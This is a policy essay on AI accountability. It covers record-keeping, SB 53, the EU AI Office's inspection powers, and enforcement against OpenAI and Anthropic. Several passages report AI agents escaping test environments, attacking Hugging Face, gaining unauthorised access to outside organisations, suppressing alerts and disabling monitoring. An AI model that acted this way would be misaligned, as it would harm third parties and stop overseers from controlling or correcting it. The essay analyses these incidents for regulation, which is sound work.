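Gallagher is a critic of these companies, and OpenAI's reading of its rule may be defensible. But xAI's explanation is weak, because a coding agent that lies about its work can do a lot of damage.

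Companies can also change the rule itself. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models came close to certain dangers. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

Published records made these companies easier to criticise. Gallagher could compare xAI's rule with its test score only because xAI had published a rule, and a company that published nothing would have avoided the embarrassment. In Bovens's terms, though, the companies gave accounts that no forum could reject, and each company judged its own explanation.

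### Paperwork in place of safety

One criticism of record-keeping is that a company can produce documents instead of making its product safer. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the act (SB 53) requires developers to disclose what they intend to do but does not verify that they do it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a developer could identify a substantial catastrophic risk and have no duty under the law to reduce it.

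That objection goes slightly too far, because SB 53 makes large developers follow their own published frameworks, including any promise to reduce a risk. But the developer writes the framework, so it can avoid the duty by promising less. According to Gallagher, Anthropic did something like this just before SB 53 took effect, when it published a separate, thinner document to satisfy the law and left its more detailed commitments voluntary. A company may have good reasons not to turn an ambitious goal into a legal duty while the science is changing. Even so, the law seems to have given a relatively careful lab a reason to promise the state less than it had promised the public.

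Paperwork is most likely to replace safety work when developers can complete it with a statement such as "we take child safety seriously". The risk is lower when they must report a result, such as how often a chatbot gave a child dangerous advice in 500 test conversations, because somebody has to run those conversations. The result still protects nobody unless someone must act on it. Similarly, Jenkins and colleagues think logs and explanations support compliance only when they are connected to concrete duties and powers to intervene.

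### How record-keeping changes what people record

A company usually decides what goes into its records, which affects what an overseer can see. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) argue that keeping records also changes the work those records describe. They build on an idea from the 1990s that an organisation has to rearrange an activity before computers can track it. They call this rearrangement and its side effects "accountability capture" when the purpose is to hold somebody accountable.

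For example, an employer that wants evidence of attendance may count how often employees swipe their cards at the door. Some employees then swipe in, have a coffee and go home. The record of swipes is accurate, but it is misleading evidence of work. Amazon responded by requiring visits of at least two hours, but employees can still game the new rule.

Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who worked with algorithmic systems in 21 countries. Twenty-three reported that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described people making mass changes to data to meet their targets, then undoing the changes after the audit. But 58 agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those thought the change was for the better. Some employees became more careful, for example.

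The survey shows that these things happen, but not how often at AI labs. Its participants, recruited online, worked with many kinds of algorithms, and most had five years' experience or less.

There is some evidence of the same pressure at Anthropic, whose original safety policy would have required a slowdown if its models crossed certain thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, has said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe this led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But people writing up a finding that would stop a launch have a reason to word it gently. It would help if they reported to someone other than the head of the product.

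### Why doubts go unwritten

Lawsuits give companies another reason to leave information out. Wan and colleagues note that publishing terms of use can help a company defend itself in court, while reporting risks could make lawsuits more likely. This may partly explain why all 13 companies in the index publish their terms but only four publish timely results from risk tests. Internal documents, such as the privacy engineer's objection to the chatbot's memory, carry the same danger.

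Suppose AI companies launch 1,000 risky features. If staff keep their doubts to themselves, 100 launches end in an accident that costs someone $1 million, and the victims win 40% of their claims. If staff write their doubts down, managers fix some of the faults and only 60 launches end in an accident. But the victims can show that the company knew of the danger, so they win 70% of their claims. The table compares these outcomes with those under two possible reforms. One keeps written safety reviews out of court, so victims still win only 40%. The other counts a missing record against the company, so victims win 60% even when staff wrote nothing.

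| What staff do, and the rule | Accidents | Companies pay | Victims who get nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent, no reform | 100 | $40 million | 60 |
| Write doubts down, no reform | 60 | $42 million | 18 |
| Write doubts down, reviews protected | 60 | $24 million | 36 |
| Stay silent, missing records count against the company | 100 | $60 million | 40 |

Without reform, companies save $2 million by not writing down their doubts, although writing them down would prevent 40 accidents. Either reform makes it cheaper to write them down than to leave them out. The rule on missing records is better for victims, because companies then record their doubts and only 18 victims get nothing, compared with 36 if the law protects the reviews.

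A 2005 American law already lets hospitals keep analyses of their own errors out of court if they prepare them for an approved safety organisation, but patients' medical records remain available. An AI law could likewise protect engineers' discussion of an accident while leaving test results and logs open to the victim's lawyers. Because companies would be tempted to put every awkward document in the protected file, the protection should cover reviews after an incident but not approvals before a launch. A victim needs the approval records to show what the company knew when it took the risk.

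If missing records count against a company, a manager can satisfy the rule with an uninformative record such as "risks considered and accepted". The rule would work only if a legislature or court also specified what the record must contain.

### Fixed forms

The case for fixed forms is strongest for public documents, because they are hard to compare. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section headings in the documents they analysed, with information about use spread across 97 of them. They propose a short set of required fields in a format that software can read. Their automated scoring of 50 models cost less than $3, so a regulator could afford to check every major model for blank fields each week.

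The ODI (the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit) criticises the open text boxes in the EU's form because they let companies give sparse answers. It wants specific criteria and a version the public can read. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes that a company's release software generate each system card, sign it, and match it to the version on sale. This would deal well with cards that describe an outdated version of the product.

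A fixed form shows which answers are missing, but it doesn't ensure that the answers given are true, and it soon omits new risks. A form from 2019 probably wouldn't have included a question about whether a model could spend a customer's money. Release software can fill in a version number, but it can't detect an engineer's doubts. The most useful addition would be a field for objections, like the one in the chatbot company's decision record. The person approving the launch would have to sign the entry even if it was "none". Writing a false "none" would be riskier than writing a vague paragraph, because an old email could show that someone had objected.

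### Letting outsiders in

Independent testers can check a company's statements against the system itself, but few companies allow much of this testing. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers called the outside assessments of leading models "far from independent". Staufer and colleagues found documented outside testing for only three of 30 agents.

Access would have resolved some of Gallagher's disputes better than others. Google said its February 2026 update ran on Gemini 3 Pro, but it released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, and Gallagher suspects that users were already using the newer model. An auditor able to inspect Google's servers could have settled this. The arguments with xAI and OpenAI were about what a rule meant, so more testing would not have helped. Resolving them required someone with the authority to interpret the rule before the launch.

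Gallagher also warns that an auditor can only check a company against some standard. A company will pass if it wrote that standard to be easy to satisfy. In financial auditing, by contrast, an independent board writes the accounting rules. Even if AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards yet, as the policy analyst Dean Ball argues, it doesn't follow that companies should write the rules for their own audits.

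The ODI would like independent researchers to assess a model's likely effects before release. It points to the EU's Digital Services Act, which has a procedure for vetting researchers who want platforms' data. Vetting matters because a tester who can examine a model's weights might leak them, and conversation logs contain private information. Companies could keep both on their own computers and let testers work there, provided the companies didn't also choose which findings to publish.

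### The launch of GPT-4o

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, much could depend on the documents from a single week. The parents suing OpenAI allege that it brought forward the launch of GPT-4o, the model their son used, to 13 May 2024 to get ahead of Google, and compressed months of planned safety testing into one week. OpenAI denies that it is liable for his death.

The public record is of limited use here. OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card on 8 August 2024, 87 days after the launch, so the card isn't evidence of what managers had read in May. Internal documents could settle more:

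| Question | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| Did OpenAI shorten the tests? | The original test plan and the dated results |
| Who decided to launch, and on what grounds? | A signed launch approval |
| Did staff object? | Messages or minutes from that week, if they include an objection |
| Would longer testing have found the fault? | No launch document, though the test plan would help |
| Did the fault contribute to the death? | No launch document; the court would need the conversations and other evidence |

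The absence of objections in the messages doesn't prove that everybody agreed, because people may have objected in person. A shortened schedule wouldn't prove that the missing tests mattered, either. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. If the tests originally planned used mostly short exchanges, the company could have completed them all and still missed the problem.

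## Who enforces these duties?

The parents in *Raine* can ask a court to order OpenAI to hand over its documents from that week. Most people who worry about an AI product have no lawsuit, so they depend on someone else to question the developer and act on the answers.

| Who checks | What they can demand | Heaviest penalty | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Documents, answers and access to a model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | May not reach internal tests |
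| State attorneys general | Documents under subpoena, and court orders | $1 million per violation under SB 53; $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations, under the RAISE Act | Have to win in court |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Documents and testimony | Usually a binding order, with fines for breaking it | No AI statute to enforce |
| Outside auditors | Whatever the company or a regulator lets them see | None | Mostly need an invitation |
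| Whistleblowers | Nothing, but they may already know the answer | None | Risk their careers |

The penalties differ widely in size. The EU could fine a developer with $20 billion in annual sales up to $600 million, or 11 days of sales. One violation of SB 53 would cost the same developer at most $1 million, or 26 minutes of sales. Fines for multiple violations can add up, but a company of that size would hardly delay a launch to avoid a single fine.

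### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models increase in steps. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, it can request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* lets it evaluate the model, using outside experts and the source code if necessary. *Article 93* covers restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model.

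The AI Act calls all of these "requests", but under the European Commission's *Article 101* the Commission can fine a provider that refuses one or gives misleading answers. This power took effect on 2 August. Before then, Anthropic had agreed to share its Mythos model with the EU, but only in June 2026 after months of requests, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators' access may include the model's weights and everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the provider stop logging what the evaluators do, so that the provider can't see which weaknesses they are looking for.

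Under the legal texts, the Commission can restrict models from the European market. In urgent cases it can do so before it opens formal proceedings, if it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, was therefore wrong when he told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from that market. He has a better point when he adds that a restriction might not matter if people can still get the model online.

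Staffing may be a bigger limit. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. By early September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, so it had little more than one safety specialist per company. It can also draw on a panel of 60 independent scientists, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

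Enforcement can also provoke threats of trade retaliation. After the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs. The Commission has to consider whether a fine on an American lab would cost European exporters more than it costs the lab.

### The first European test

The first test of these powers concerns OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and a similar case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but it judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, as Euronews reported on 14 October in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

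That judgement matters because a company that volunteers documents decides what to leave out, whereas a formal request specifies what it must supply and by when. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, had described the topics of the first requests five days earlier, Constantin reports. They were security (including whether models run in environments they can't break out of), outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models.

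On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

If the Commission opens proceedings, it must send each company its preliminary findings before it can impose a fine. The company has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. The Commission can then fine the company, close the case or make promised improvements binding. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

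The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each formal step in the investigation restarts this period, so a company can't escape a fine simply by answering slowly. The total can't exceed ten years, not counting time in court.

However, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about three weeks before the Commission's power to fine took effect. The underlying duties had already applied for almost a year, but a court might not let the Commission fine OpenAI for earlier conduct. The Commission would have a stronger case against any failure that continued into August.

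### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The companies' main defence is likely to be the research exemption. Article 2, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, exempts research, testing and development from the Act until a model or system reaches the market or goes into service, and OpenAI was testing unreleased models. Recital 25, in the text from Mishcon de Reya, extends the exemption to companies developing a product.

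The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather reliable data. An agent on Hugging Face's servers was outside the laboratory, but nobody at OpenAI had planned a trial there. A company could therefore argue that the exemption covers a test that escapes the laboratory by accident, as well as one that stays inside it.

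Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute rejects this result. He told MLex that the Act can't be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and said it would judge each incident separately.

In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025), who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, interprets the Act as exempting tests done before a model is used internally. In his view, the Act applies once staff use the model for real work, unless the company developed the model and put it into service solely for scientific research.

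This reading would help little with the case over Hugging Face, which began with a test. It would matter more for agents that OpenAI uses internally, some of which disabled the company's monitoring. But the Act's definition of putting a system into service refers to a company's own use "in the Union", and OpenAI is based in San Francisco.

The Commission's best argument is that, as Pistillo notes, the provider of a powerful model must assess and reduce its risks throughout the model's life, including during development before release. If a lab later sells the model in Europe, the Commission can ask how the lab controlled it during testing. People familiar with the Commission's preparations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

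The wording seems to support the companies' position on the tests themselves and the Commission's on models that later reach customers. This leaves a bad gap, because a lab could avoid the duty by never releasing its most dangerous model. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, thinks it would need updating if the exemption is that broad. California's SB 53 avoids the problem by expressly covering catastrophic risks from internal use.

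Making the exemption too narrow is also risky. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish code or models alongside their papers could face the same requirements as Meta or Google, without the time, budget or expertise to meet them. Lawmakers could protect them by ending the exemption only for models above the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk, since hardly any university could afford to train one.

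### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The suit doesn't depend on SB 53, whose definition of a critical safety incident the attack probably didn't meet. As Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, explains, it rests on two older kinds of law:

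- Public nuisance. The state argues that OpenAI endangered the public by testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to contain them.
- Unfair competition. The state argues that OpenAI misled its users and the public about its testing.

Public nuisance law began with problems like blocked roads, but California cities and counties have also used it to make paint companies pay for removing lead paint from homes. The paint was already on people's walls, whereas much of the danger Bonta describes is in what OpenAI's agents might do next. To support the claim, Bonta says in the complaint that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing.

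The claim about misleading statements looks easier to prove, because the court can compare what OpenAI said with what it knew. Bonta also doesn't have to show a financial loss, a requirement that makes LASST's private suit under the same law harder.

California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from the allegedly risky ones, and pay $2,500 for each violation. The total penalty would depend on what the court counted as a violation. It would be $200,000 if the court counted only 80 losses of control, but could reach $2.5 billion if it counted a misleading statement to each of a million users.

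OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major lab has identified, Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He pointed to OpenAI's technical and independent reports, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for spotting agents that depart from instructions.

The first part of this reply is weak, because if every lab knows that its agents may escape, each has more reason to contain them before a test. The improvements are more relevant, because an order to change OpenAI's future conduct makes less sense if the company has already made the change. Bonta responds by pointing to OpenAI's own disclosure in October that its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

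The suit may also produce better evidence. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September and, according to the complaint, the company sent mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. A judge can now decide which documents the state is entitled to see.

Other states have focused on ordinary users. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally in June over ChatGPT, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI and Altman ignored repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. Farrell (2026) reported in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California* that OpenAI faced suits in eight states by November.

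### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC, the US national consumer protection agency, has no special power over AI, but it can investigate unfair or deceptive practices in almost any industry. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The inquiry began that summer, and the agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

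Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. According to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), the FTC said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

Testimony could fill a gap in the documents. If an executive approved a launch by phone and left no record of the reasons, the FTC can still question the executive about them under oath.

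The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It normally obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. This makes the agency better at supervising a company after it has been caught than at deterring it beforehand. The FTC also has to prove that a practice was deceptive or unfair. A lab that openly admitted its tests were dangerous would not be deceiving anyone, so the agency would have to show that the tests were unfair. That requires substantial harm to consumers, and Hugging Face's engineers are not the typical consumers the law was written to protect.

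### What Congress might add

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals that would create a dedicated federal regulator, and none was law on 4 December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how early the government would step in:

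| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Government approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Requiring approval before release would not have protected Hugging Face, because the models that attacked it had not been released. Evaluators inside the company might have seen the warning signs in May and June. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and by then labs will have replaced their current models several times.

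None of the three would override stronger state laws. That matters because the main goal of companies that dislike answering to many states has been "pre-emption", in which a federal law displaces state law. In July 2025 Congress rejected a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, after Bonta and others had opposed it, according to the California Attorney General's Office. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal those laws by itself, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act stand unless a court or Congress overrides them.

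Under a single national standard, a developer could report an incident once, and a small state without technical staff would get the same protection as California. But if Congress displaced state law before the federal regulator was working, there could be a year or two when nobody enforced state or federal rules. Bonta's suit might survive even then, because it relies on general laws that also apply to paint and advertising.

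### Auditors and whistleblowers

Regulators often don't know which document to ask for, so they need help from people who have seen how a company works internally. Outside auditors can help, but usually only if the company agrees. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but doesn't require them to use any. The EU's code of practice goes further and calls for independent evaluations of models with systemic risk. A signatory can skip them if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.

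The Commission has stricter rules for experts it appoints itself. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared ownership, staff or resources. It would have to look carefully at METR, which relied on free access from OpenAI for its investigation. But excluding everyone with such ties could leave too few people who know how to do the work. The better safeguard is for the regulator to choose the questions, control publication and pay for the work.

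Whistleblowers can report problems to a regulator without being asked. Staff at OpenAI saw agents break out of their limits weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and any of them could have alerted a regulator, though they would have taken a risk by doing so. Until May 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. It then dropped those terms and said it had never taken anyone's shares away.

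SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager who can act on it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem. The EU's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

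The Californian protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The privacy engineer who objected to the chatbot's memory would not qualify, because a shared tablet revealing a pregnancy is not a critical safety incident. She could still use the state's general whistleblower law if she reasonably believed the company was breaking another law. If the launch was careless but legal, she would have very little protection.

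### Promises with no enforcer

Voluntary commitments would need less enforcement if companies reliably kept them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed about eight promises from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, with an average of 17%. The scores are based only on public evidence, so some companies may have kept promises without saying so. But a promise gives the public little reason to trust a company if people can't tell whether the company has kept it.

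At or after a 2024 summit in Seoul, 20 companies promised to publish safety policies for their most powerful models. METR counted 12 published policies in 2025, and no government could penalise the other eight companies for not publishing one.

Critics conclude that companies can drop self-governance whenever it becomes expensive. Several labs have weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause development, which is good evidence for this. A competitor that ignores such a pledge gains an advantage, so even a sincere company comes under pressure to do the same.

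A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. If a lab tells the public that it tests every model in a sealed environment and it doesn't, the FTC or a state can sue it for deception. Bonta's suit relies partly on this idea. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

Breaking a promise is therefore riskier for a company than withdrawing it. A company can announce that it will no longer pause at a certain danger level, then pass that level the next day without deceiving anyone. Only a duty that the company didn't write and can't cancel solves this problem.

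### Is there already enough law?

Arba Kokalari's argument that Europe already has a full rulebook is stronger on enforcement than on compensation. The Commission has not yet fined a general-purpose model provider, so it is too early to say that its powers have failed. The American lawsuits also show that existing laws can apply to new kinds of conduct.

More rules would also burden small firms the most. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) found in September that many of the issues most important to AI providers remained unclear, and a large lab can afford lawyers to work through them. The EU's maximum fine is also harsher on small firms relative to their sales. It is €15 million for any firm with turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with €10 million in sales could in theory be fined one and a half times its annual sales. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, but the risk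 might still worry an investor.

This is a weak objection to supervising OpenAI or Anthropic, which can afford to comply. It supports aiming rules at large developers, as SB 53 does by reserving its most extensive duties for those with more than $500 million in revenue.

Relying on existing law also means waiting. California sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and an appeal could add years. If the research exemption covers the attack, the existing European rules won't be enough, however vigorously the Commission or a regulator with a larger staff enforces them.
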